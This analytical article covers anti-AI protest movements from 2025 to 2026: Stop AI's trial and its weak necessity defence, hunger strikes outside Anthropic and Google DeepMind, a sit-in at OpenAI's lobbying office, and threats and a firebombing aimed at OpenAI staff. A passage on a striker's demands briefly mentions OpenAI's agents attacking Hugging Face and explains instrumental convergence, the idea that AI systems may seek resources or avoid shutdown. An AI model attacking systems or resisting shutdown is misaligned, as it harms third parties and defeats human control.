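| Refusal to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave |

The District Attorney's press release describes the last count as a refusal to disperse "at a riot", which overstates the disorder that afternoon. The prosecution's own account describes people sitting down and declining to move, and Section 409 also covers unlawful assemblies.

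Mishaan said the trial judge, Michael Begert, dismissed one of the four convictions, for business interference, because of First Amendment issues, as Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports. She presumably meant the count under section 602.1(a), which exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. The other three convictions stood, including the one for trespass that requires intent to obstruct the business.

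Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven after credit for time in custody. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. The order is arguably the harshest part of the sentence for an activist because it also covers the sidewalk a few feet away, where police had told the protesters in February 2025 that they could continue.

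Kaufmyn was due to start her sentence on 14 August. That month she spoke to Democracy Now! from the county jail, in an interview titled *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. The programme introduced her as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. Reichstadter had been held in the same jail the previous December, so the claim is true only if it refers to serving a sentence.

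Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner was still missing when her trial began. When the court sentenced Kaufmyn, neither Reichstadter nor Kirchner had gone before a jury, and the press has reported no plea, dismissal or verdict for either of them.

### What California requires for necessity

California's standard jury instruction on necessity sets a demanding test. The defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else, with no adequate legal alternative and without creating a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent. Her belief that the act was necessary must have been both sincere and reasonable. She also must not have substantially contributed to the emergency, and Kaufmyn clearly had not.

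The procedure makes the test even harder to meet. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who pleads necessity must show that she more likely than not meets every requirement. Before the jury can consider the defence, the judge must find that there is enough evidence for each requirement.

Kaufmyn's timetable makes it difficult to call February 2025 an emergency. At a press conference that November, she said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Courts usually have a much more immediate danger in mind, as when a prisoner escapes because other inmates are about to attack him. Her best reply would be that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. If AI systems reach a point after which nobody can control them, it will be too late to act by the time the harm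 is visible. That is a strong argument for early legislation, but it does less to excuse a trespass on one particular Saturday, and Reichstadter's statement that "no one knows how close that edge is" weakened it further.

The defence probably fails on the requirement that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative. The police offered a lawful place to demonstrate a few steps from the door to the protesters, who could also have lobbied, petitioned or sued, as other groups have done. Activists tend to answer that such methods have not worked, but courts rarely accept this. In United States v. Schoon (1991), which concerned a protest at a tax office against American policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that lawful political action remains a reasonable alternative as long as Congress might change its mind. The ruling does not bind California's own courts. It also fits a protest against a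 government better than one against a company, because Congress had voted on aid to El Salvador, while nobody had voted on whether OpenAI should build superintelligence. Still, a legislature could forbid the work, and a judge would probably say that Kaufmyn should have asked for such a law.

In November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn had stood trial. According to Ngugi's *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI* (2026), they want AI capabilities frozen at current levels. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze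 Frontier AI* (2026).

The suit came 21 months after the blockade, and no court had ruled on it when Bot Mutiny reported the filing, so it does not prove that Kaufmyn had an adequate alternative. A private plaintiff under that law must also show a loss of money or property, which someone who only fears extinction would struggle to do. But the suit makes it harder for the next blockader to argue that no legal alternative exists.

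If the non-profits won, they would remove a different obstacle to the necessity defence. In People v. Garziano (1991), a California appeals court refused the defence to anti-abortion protesters who had trespassed at a clinic, because a legal abortion could not count as the harm to be prevented. Developing frontier AI was also legal in February 2025. The comparison is not exact, since women then had a constitutional right to an abortion and nobody has a constitutional right to build superintelligence. A ruling that the work is unlawful would make courts more likely to recognise it as a harm, but it would also show that people can get a remedy without a blockade.

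Kaufmyn's strongest argument is that she did not cause a greater harm than the one she was trying to prevent. Nobody was hurt, the office was closed, and the police cut the chain off the same day. Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained door could in principle trap people in a fire, but that danger was slight compared with even a small chance of extinction.

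There is also little doubt about Kaufmyn's sincerity, and respected figures share her fear. Stop AI's members often cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 20% chance that the kinds of AI now in development will wipe out humanity. Kaufmyn quoted Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". Russell could lend his authority to the same concern, and a jury could well find on this evidence that it is reasonable to fear AI.

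But California law requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that *this particular act* was necessary to prevent the harm. Shutting the front doors of a closed office for part of a Saturday could not prevent extinction by itself. It could only help by drawing attention, which might bring in more supporters, who might persuade a government to intervene. The longer that chain of events, the less the case resembles those for which courts created the defence. Russell is well qualified to say how dangerous AI might be, but his expertise would not help him show that the padlock made a difference.

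In a statement that Quartz published, Stop AI described all its actions, including the blockades, as an attempt to slow OpenAI down. A weekday blockade, with staff trying to get in, would fit that description better. Even then, OpenAI has other offices, its staff can work elsewhere, and its models train in distant data centres.

### What the jury heard

Begert let the defence call Russell, an expert witness who thinks AI is dangerous. Kaufmyn said afterwards that, given his testimony, she was surprised the jury had convicted her on every count. Neither the District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF reports whether Begert told the jurors that they could acquit her on grounds of necessity.

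Russell's appearance does not show whether the judge allowed the necessity defence. A judge may admit an expert for another purpose, such as helping to explain what a defendant intended, and may still rule after hearing the evidence that the defence does not meet every requirement. Before the trial, Kaufmyn estimated that it would last about ten days with the necessity defence and less without it, but the accounts of the verdict do not say how long the trial lasted.

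The meaning of the conviction depends on whether the jurors received the instruction. If they did, they unanimously rejected the defence, though they might have agreed with Russell about the danger and still found that it was not imminent or that Kaufmyn could have protested from the sidewalk. If they did not, they decided only that she had sat in front of a chained door and refused to leave, which she had never denied. Stop AI had promised a trial in which ordinary people would be asked about extinction. The jurors certainly heard about it, but they may not have been asked to decide anything about it.

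The prosecutor, Michael Foley, praised the jury for staying focused on "the facts of the case and the governing law". Kaufmyn said of the verdict, "It really made me disappointed in humans."

### Why Stop AI turned to City Hall

Kaufmyn announced her sentence at another press conference outside City Hall, again with about 20 supporters. She said she and her fellow organisers had begun to shift their attention from company executives to the legislators in City Hall before the court barred her from OpenAI's offices, because "really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies." Stop AI had already held demonstrations at City Hall.

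This is a sensible view of who holds power, since executives had ignored the group for two years. But it is hard to reconcile with the necessity defence, because a defendant who says that elected officials are the proper people to stop OpenAI has named a lawful alternative to blocking its doors. She could reply that the officials were not doing their job.

She wanted to win over all the city's supervisors, but "especially" Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors. They had met when she was a professor and union organiser at City College and he sat on its board, and he had once attended her divorce party. Personal ties like these have more influence on a local politician than on the head of an AI company. But even a friendly Board of Supervisors could not enact the permanent international ban that Stop AI wants. Gazetteer SF noted that the group had struggled to gain support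 in San Francisco despite growing public anger about data centres and the risks of AI.

From jail, Kaufmyn kept to the group's broader message, moving from extinction to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, mass surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Some of those harms are already happening, so she would not need to prove they are imminent. But legislatures and courts routinely handle employment, privacy and product safety, so a judge would be even less likely to agree that these harms left her no choice but to block a door.

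The change of target was only partial, since Stop AI was back at a company's door for the sit-in at Anthropic that November.

### The students in OpenAI's lobbying office

On Monday 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn was due in jail, a different group of activists protested at an OpenAI office for an unrelated reason. More than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, which is a few blocks from the White House and houses an OpenAI lobbying office called the Workshop. They stayed for two hours with a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future". Police then arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry and split them between three stations, according to an incident report that Wilkins obtained (*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

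The students complained mainly about money in politics, and some carried signs that said "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, was projected to spend $200 million on that year's midterm elections. Super PACs are political funds that may raise and spend without limit. Common Dreams also reported that OpenAI had lobbied to stop states from writing their own AI rules, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump.

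QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest, one of a series held in more than 20 states in August that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". The students had come from a training session on campus organising that both groups ran with the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections. She said her friends had chosen to risk arrest "to bring the fight to OpenAI".

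The lobbying office was a more fitting target than the doors on Third Street, because the students objected to lobbying and were interrupting it on a working day. Individual politicians could also meet the students' demand by refusing the industry's money and voting for regulation, without waiting for China or a rival company. Refusing the money would not stop OpenAI from training its next model, but it might make a legislature more willing to pass the kind of law that Kaufmyn was by then asking San Francisco's supervisors to support.

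## Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Guido Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 and began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September. Within two weeks, three other men were fasting, two outside Google DeepMind in London and one in India, who livestreamed his fast. Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop developing frontier AI, while the men in London asked only that DeepMind promise to stop if other AI companies did.

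### Reichstadter's thirty days

Reichstadter, 45, had owned a jewellery business in Florida, according to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025). He set up a folding chair and a chalkboard by an entrance on Howard Street and lived on water, electrolytes and vitamins. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to demand that she declare a climate emergency.

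His public statement appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm already done. He also asked them to do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful general AI, and to make sure the public knew how dangerous it was. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that he, like the protesters in London, wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but his statement did not include that condition.

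He also left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a security guard in the lobby. Reichstadter wrote that if Amodei would not stop, he should meet him in person and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," Reichstadter said on the ninth day, as quoted in Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. A few days later he told The San Francisco Standard that he would go on until Amodei agreed to see him.

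So ending the fast required much less than the demand on the chalkboard. Amodei could probably have ended it with a conversation, without stopping model training. He may have worried that agreeing to meet would encourage other people to fast for a meeting.

Anthropic has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals, but Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, defended the choice to protest there in a comment under the LessWrong post, a few hours before he began his own fast in London. He argued that security at OpenAI would probably remove a protester sooner, because Stop AI's blockades had already caused trouble there. He also said that many Anthropic employees were worried about AI and might start arguing with each other about a hunger striker at the entrance, and that Amodei, who had spoken publicly about the risks, would look inconsistent if he treated the protester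 badly.

Reichstadter was thinking about Anthropic's employees. On a video call with one of the London strikers, he told the story of Sodom, in which Abraham persuades God to spare the city if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

He stopped after 30 days without meeting Amodei. In his closing statement, which Morgan quotes, he attacked "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the industry. A year later he held his next fast at a government building.

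### A promise from Demis Hassabis

Trazzi, who was 29, began his hunger strike on 5 September in a camping chair facing Google DeepMind's lobby. He asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, to "publicly state that DeepMind will halt the development of frontier AI models" if every other big developer agreed to stop too. An open letter a few days later specified that this meant companies in China as well as the West.

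He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that in choosing his demand he had looked for something that would improve the world and that Hassabis "might actually do" within a couple of weeks. He complained that many people wrongly thought he wanted AI development to end the next day. He hoped that one promise would lead to others. He told Business Insider, in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), that if enough chief executives made the same statement, the result would be "global coordination around a pause", which he ideally wanted an international agreement to enforce.

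In the same interview he put the demand more loosely, as a promise not to *release* any more frontier models if the others stopped. The written version is better because it covers development. A company could keep the weaker promise and still train more powerful systems for its own researchers to use, which is what worries people most about recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. He had left a master's degree in AI without finishing his thesis because he had come to think the main problem was the race between companies, not a technical one. He made the same request of Hassabis and said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

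Trazzi fasted for about a week. He fainted, two doctors advised him to stop, and he announced the end of his strike on 11 September. Sheremet fasted for 16 days and finished on 23 September, within the range he had set himself.

### The fast in Bengaluru

Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old graduate of the engineering school IIT Delhi, fasted in Bengaluru and streamed the fast on YouTube. He was on day 13 when ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* profiled him. He had committed to at least 18 days but set no condition for ending the strike.

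Shadrach demanded that governments, above all those of the United States and China, sign legally binding treaties to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He feared that it could cause human extinction or let the people who controlled it rule the world. He offered to strike in person if someone could solve his visa problem and give him $20,000.

His demand matched the size of the problem better than those of the other three men, but he was the least likely to be noticed by anyone who could grant it. Most of the comments on his channel were about his health. One viewer told him that the fast wasn't working and that continuing would be irrational.

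### How the companies and the press responded

Neither company publicly answered the strikers. Neither immediately replied to Business Insider, and Morgan found in February 2026 that neither had responded. Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter, so Hassabis probably knew what the strikers outside DeepMind wanted.

Waite reports that several researchers from Google DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, and one came out during the interview because he thought the discussion was important. Many more walked past with their eyes on the ground. Trazzi later claimed "internal support from employees at DeepMind" in a forum post called *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. The press reported no resulting resignations or staff petitions.

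Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, and Trazzi also cited coverage by The Telegraph and Sky News. That was a lot of coverage for four people, three of whom fasted on pavements. By comparison, a few dozen people had demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June.

By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for. No public evidence connects that remark to the fasts. He had been warning about the dangers of AI for years and may simply have been giving his own view.

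### What a hunger strike needs to work

A fast has no direct effect on its target's business. It depends on a series of reactions in other people.

A hunger strike shows more conviction than holding a sign for an hour. Few people will go without food for a month for a cause they only half believe in, so onlookers have a reason to take the striker seriously. The striker also names something that would end the fast, which makes the target appear to share responsibility for the striker's suffering. The strike also needs an audience whose opinion the target cares about, such as voters, customers or its own staff, because otherwise the target can simply wait.

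*Starving for Change*, a 2008 study by Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm, found that hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004 usually targeted governments. The historical record therefore offers less guidance on hunger strikes against companies, although opponents of nuclear weapons work also fasted in 1983 and 2007.

Hunger strikes in prison show why states are easier to pressure. A prison controls an inmate's food, medical care and visitors, and the public will hold the government responsible if he dies in his cell. In the winter of 2025–26, eight Palestine Action activists refused food in British prisons while awaiting trial. The last of them, Umer Khalid, went 17 days without food and three without water. In hospital he had to choose between treatment and likely death within 24 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner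 Ends Hunger Strike in UK*.

Khalid ended his strike after the prison governor agreed to meet him. He then received mail and clothes that the prison had withheld, and the governor's staff lifted restrictions on his visitors. These were small gains that one official could grant, and Khalid did not get bail. Several of the others had stopped earlier, after the government denied a $2.7 billion contract to a subsidiary of the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems. The strikers could count that as a success, but the timing does not show that the fast influenced the decision.

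A hunger strike may not win its main demand even if strikers die. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981 while seeking recognition as political prisoners. Margaret Thatcher's government refused to give them that status, though it let prisoners wear their own clothes soon after the strike ended.

Hunger strikers outside prison need supporters to make up for the pressure that custody would provide. Sonam Wangchuk, an Indian activist, fasted for 26 days in the summer of 2026 in solidarity with a student-led protest movement that had been demonstrating for over a month. The students' protests gave the government a reason to act before his health failed. *Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk ends hunger strike* (Sinico, 2026) reports that he stopped after what he called a "long negotiation" over various conditions, and because he feared violence in the country.

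The men outside the AI offices were not in custody and had no crowd of supporters. Anthropic owed Reichstadter no duty of care, and he could go home whenever he liked. His best available audience was the company's employees, who were hard to replace and included people who shared some of his fears. Trazzi's case for choosing Anthropic was therefore good, but it depended on employees making the argument inside the company, and there is little sign that they did so forcefully enough to persuade their managers.

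### Objections from inside the movement

Some of the strikes' sharpest critics agreed with the strikers about AI. Mikhail Samin, who believes AI threatens to kill everyone, said he respected their courage but wished they had not started. He thought a fast needs a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target that will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought these fasts fell short because no AI company would change course for a handful of outsiders.

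This criticism is hard to answer when applied to Reichstadter's demand. If Anthropic had stopped alone, its rivals would have carried on, so Anthropic's managers could tell themselves that refusing was the responsible choice. Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought his own request was reasonable, given what Hassabis had already said publicly about safety.

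Samin still saw little use in the promise. He thought it very unlikely that every major company would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so the condition would never be met. He would have preferred Hassabis to ask the government to stop everyone. Another commenter saw the unlikely condition as a strength, because Google DeepMind could make the promise with almost no risk, and getting it would be a publicity victory for the protesters. However, a promise that the company would probably never have to keep also commits it to very little.

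Samin also argued that a hunger strike invites the public to see its target as evil for letting another person suffer, whereas most protests only attack a decision. People often call this moral blackmail, because the striker uses his own pain to force a choice he has not won by argument. Trazzi answered that he had never presented Hassabis as a villain. Another commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much, since anyone accused of risking human extinction will look like a villain however politely the protesters put it.

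The charge still has some force. A fast shows how strongly the striker believes something, but it offers no evidence that he is right. Someone who thought AI would cure cancer could fast just as sincerely for faster development. The charge applies least to Reichstadter's request for an explanation, because Amodei could have satisfied it by arguing back.

The strikes also endangered the strikers. Samin wrote that the movement did not need martyrs and that the men could do more good well fed. Trazzi answered that he was watching his health and that medics at King's Cross were ready to help, and he stopped when doctors told him to. One reader said he would accept death to reduce the risk of extinction by even a small percentage. With everyone's lives at stake, that reasoning can make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile, even if it is based on a guess. Another reader pointed out that a suicidal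 person could use it to justify dying when he needed help.

But caution also makes a hunger strike easier to ignore. Before Trazzi began, an acquaintance told him that Google DeepMind could ignore a striker who was not prepared to die, and that dying would only make things worse. Because Sheremet had set a three-week limit, the company knew roughly how long it had to wait. The London fast was therefore an empty threat. It makes more sense as a way to get attention and start conversations, and stopping early did little to undermine those aims.

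Trazzi replied to his acquaintance that other people might follow him. Sheremet did, and Trazzi himself had followed Reichstadter, who told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the protests in advance. Critics saw this chain of events as harmful. In a discussion of Reichstadter's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter thought the fast was closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest. The commenter feared that attention would encourage others to copy it, and reported the post to the moderators. The strikers never really resolved this concern. If the plan includes recruiting more people to fast, each recruit takes on a risk that the organiser cannot monitor, and Shadrach was fasting thousands of miles from the others.

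The same commenter expected the protest to reach only people who already agreed with it. The press coverage suggests this was too pessimistic, though Samin's worry was about the kind of attention, and some replies on X were plain mockery. Another forum member had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and thought they probably work, but was very uncertain whether the findings applied to hunger strikes.

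Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument with Samin at the end of the year. He followed up with a 22-minute documentary, which he called the best explanation he could give of why he had fasted and what the fast had achieved. The post announcing it mentions publicity and sympathetic employees but no change in Google DeepMind's policy.

### Back to San Francisco in 2026

In September 2026 Reichstadter fasted again, at San Francisco City Hall, to pressure the city's Board of Supervisors. Supervisors answer to local voters, so they have more reason than Amodei to worry about a constituent on hunger strike. But the board could not halt a training run, as Amodei could, and the march to City Hall that month had the same weakness.

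Elliot Callender, 22, returned to Anthropic's door on 23 November, four days after the company's shares began trading. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates, Davis reported in Gizmodo.

Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. The list is much more detailed than anything the 2025 strikers published. The table is based on TechSpot's account.

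| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| A warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product | Anthropic |
| An end to all AI research, development and training at Anthropic, with at least 80% of its cash and revenue spent on lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
| Ratification of a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | National governments |
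| Executive action to halt RSI within the country | California or the federal government |
| A better use of his time, such as work on improving human cognition | Callender |
| A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| A collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| A decline in his health past limits he has set | Callender, by his own rules |

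Anthropic controls only the first two, and the second would mean giving up its business. The warning is a serious attempt to find something one firm could do alone. It would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all benefit from gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, an idea called instrumental convergence. It would also have to say how long researchers have discussed extinction and describe how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

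Anthropic had already warned investors of a risk to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering, so Callender was asking it to tell customers something similar. That makes a refusal harder to defend on principle, but the commercial cost of warning customers is different, because investors expect to read about alarming risks in a prospectus and customers don't expect to when they open a chatbot. A label would not slow the training of AI models, although it might persuade some users to support regulation.

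The last four conditions let Callender stop without winning, so his life does not depend on Anthropic's decision. They address the worry about harm better than an open-ended fast does, but they weaken the pressure on Anthropic, because the company knows he may leave for reasons unrelated to it. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

Tom's Hardware reports that Callender has also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom and request a legislative session on RSI. If Anthropic accepts the warning, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

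Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. That morning Pho asked in Mission Local, a local news site, whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures, and described a gap between how urgent its advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take such measures. The gap is real but not necessarily hypocritical. Samin, for example, thinks AI could kill everyone but told the strikers to eat because he did not believe that starving would stop it.

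## Threats and violence, and how the protest groups responded

The hunger strikers risked only their own health, but two other men with links to the protest groups, one much closer than the other, are accused of threatening or attacking people at OpenAI. In November 2025 callers told police that Sam Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with trying to murder OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. As of July 2026 Kirchner was still missing and Moreno-Gama had not stood trial, so nearly everything known about either man's intentions comes from people who accuse or defend him.

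### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Stop AI gave its version in a public statement, which the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The group said that Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week who refused to give him access to the group's funds. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, and Hall was afraid that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees.

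The group kept him from accessing its money, expelled him and told the police it was worried. Members met him later on the day of the assault, when he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he was an immediate danger. On Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked, and he was not there.

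Shortly before eleven that morning, police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. According to Goldman, callers said he had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". On a police radio recording, someone said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its employees to stay indoors and, when they left, to take off their badges and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of an active threat.

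Stop AI said it was unaware of any specific threat, but the callers described a very specific one. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Kirchner's friends warned the police and that he had told one of them it was too late for nonviolence. He may have said more to one friend than to the others. It is also possible that a fear of what he might do had turned into a report of a stated threat by the time it reached the police.

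Kirchner has not given his side. Hours before the lockdown, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. In SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, Hall said he had spent two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner around the Bay Area, worried that Kirchner would hurt someone or come to harm. When Omni reported on the case in July 2026, nobody knew where Kirchner was. The known warrant for his arrest is for missing a court date in the trespass case. None of these reports mentions a charge over the alleged assault or threats.

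### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set a security gate on fire, but guards put the fire out and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and announced that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

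The federal complaint alleges that the Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Prosecutors say he admitted in the document that he had tried to kill Altman.

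He faces two separate prosecutions:

| | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats | Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, possession of an unregistered firearm |
| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years for the explosives charge, up to 10 for the firearm |

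The firearm charge need not mean that he had a gun, because federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, as AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has mostly disputed his intent. She blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and told reporters in April that the case was a property crime at best, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called it a targeted attack. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, so the document and evidence of his state of mind will probably matter more at trial than the video of the throw.

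At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. She also said he had been suffering from acute psychosis in April and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet tested the evidence, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

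### What the groups did

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the April attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member, but he had used online spaces that both groups run. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that the server was separate from the channels her group uses to organise, and that Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to become a volunteer. The denial looks accurate, though "never a member" is a fairly narrow description of someone who had been on the server for two years.

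Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

Stop AI's ban on violent talk kept such talk off its forum, as the group wanted, but it may also have removed an early warning. A moderator who sees a question like that can refuse to host the discussion, ask the person what he means or tell someone else, and Stop AI mentioned only the refusal. It would be unfair to make much of this, because most people who ask such a question online never attack anyone, and the police could have done little with the question.

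Both groups relied mainly on rules they already had. PauseAI US published a description of its rules after the lockdown in November. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and the site's security staff before a protest, and one volunteer keeps the sidewalk clear. The group wanted to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", and it bans anything that people could mistake for a threat, including pictures of blood. Organisers check the signs and have turned some away under this rule.

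PauseAI US also stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. It acknowledged organising a protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was using the name No AGI.

The Kirchner episode was much harder for Stop AI because he was one of its founders. The group expelled him, went to the police, warned security staff at the big American AI companies, and named him in public. City Journal, which is hostile to the group's ideas, gave it credit for this.

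The group was less careful in the statement's closing message to Kirchner. It told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from", and ended by promising "we WILL win". A commenter under the forum's copy of WIRED's article thought the slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to be frightened, and said that Kirchner's work on AI had to be over for good. Another supposed that the group only meant he had not yet seriously hurt anyone. The group may well have been trying to give a man in crisis a reason to come back, but OpenAI's staff could also read the message.

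Stop AI had new leaders by the following April, and said they were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Valerie Sizemore, one of the five leaders, told Goldman that some members were worried about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

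Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the groups share responsibility even though they forbid violence. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Her examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore presses activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* also discussed how abstract fears turn into threats against the people who build AI.

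The worry is reasonable because someone who believes that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone, and that lawful protest has failed, could see violence against them as self-defence. Stop AI's necessity defence relies on some of the same premises. The group is committed to nonviolence, but others who accept those premises may not be.

The argument for violence is weakest where it assumes that violence would work. Activists argue that if one company paused alone, its rivals would carry on. If so, they would also carry on after an attack on its chief executive, and the company would appoint a successor. Most of the groups want a treaty, which needs the support of governments and voters, and firebombs are a poor way to win that support. A person can therefore believe the most frightening forecasts and still conclude that violence is useless as well as wrong. This is the best argument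 for disciplined public organisation, although it may not persuade someone who is desperate or ill.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against lumping together people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate it. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who in his view turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. He thinks ignoring such concerns breeds resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of protest groups.

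People can also stay only so quiet about a danger they believe is real. A forecast that might inspire an attack can still be true, and some of the people who build AI make similar ones. After the attack, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist. But activists can choose how certain they sound and what date they give. Kirchner reportedly said it was too late for nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama's Discord post also suggested that time was running out, with a reference to midnight. A short deadline makes slow methods such as lobbying look pointless, so Remmelt Ellen's request that activists drop the 2027 date was sensible for safety as well as accuracy.

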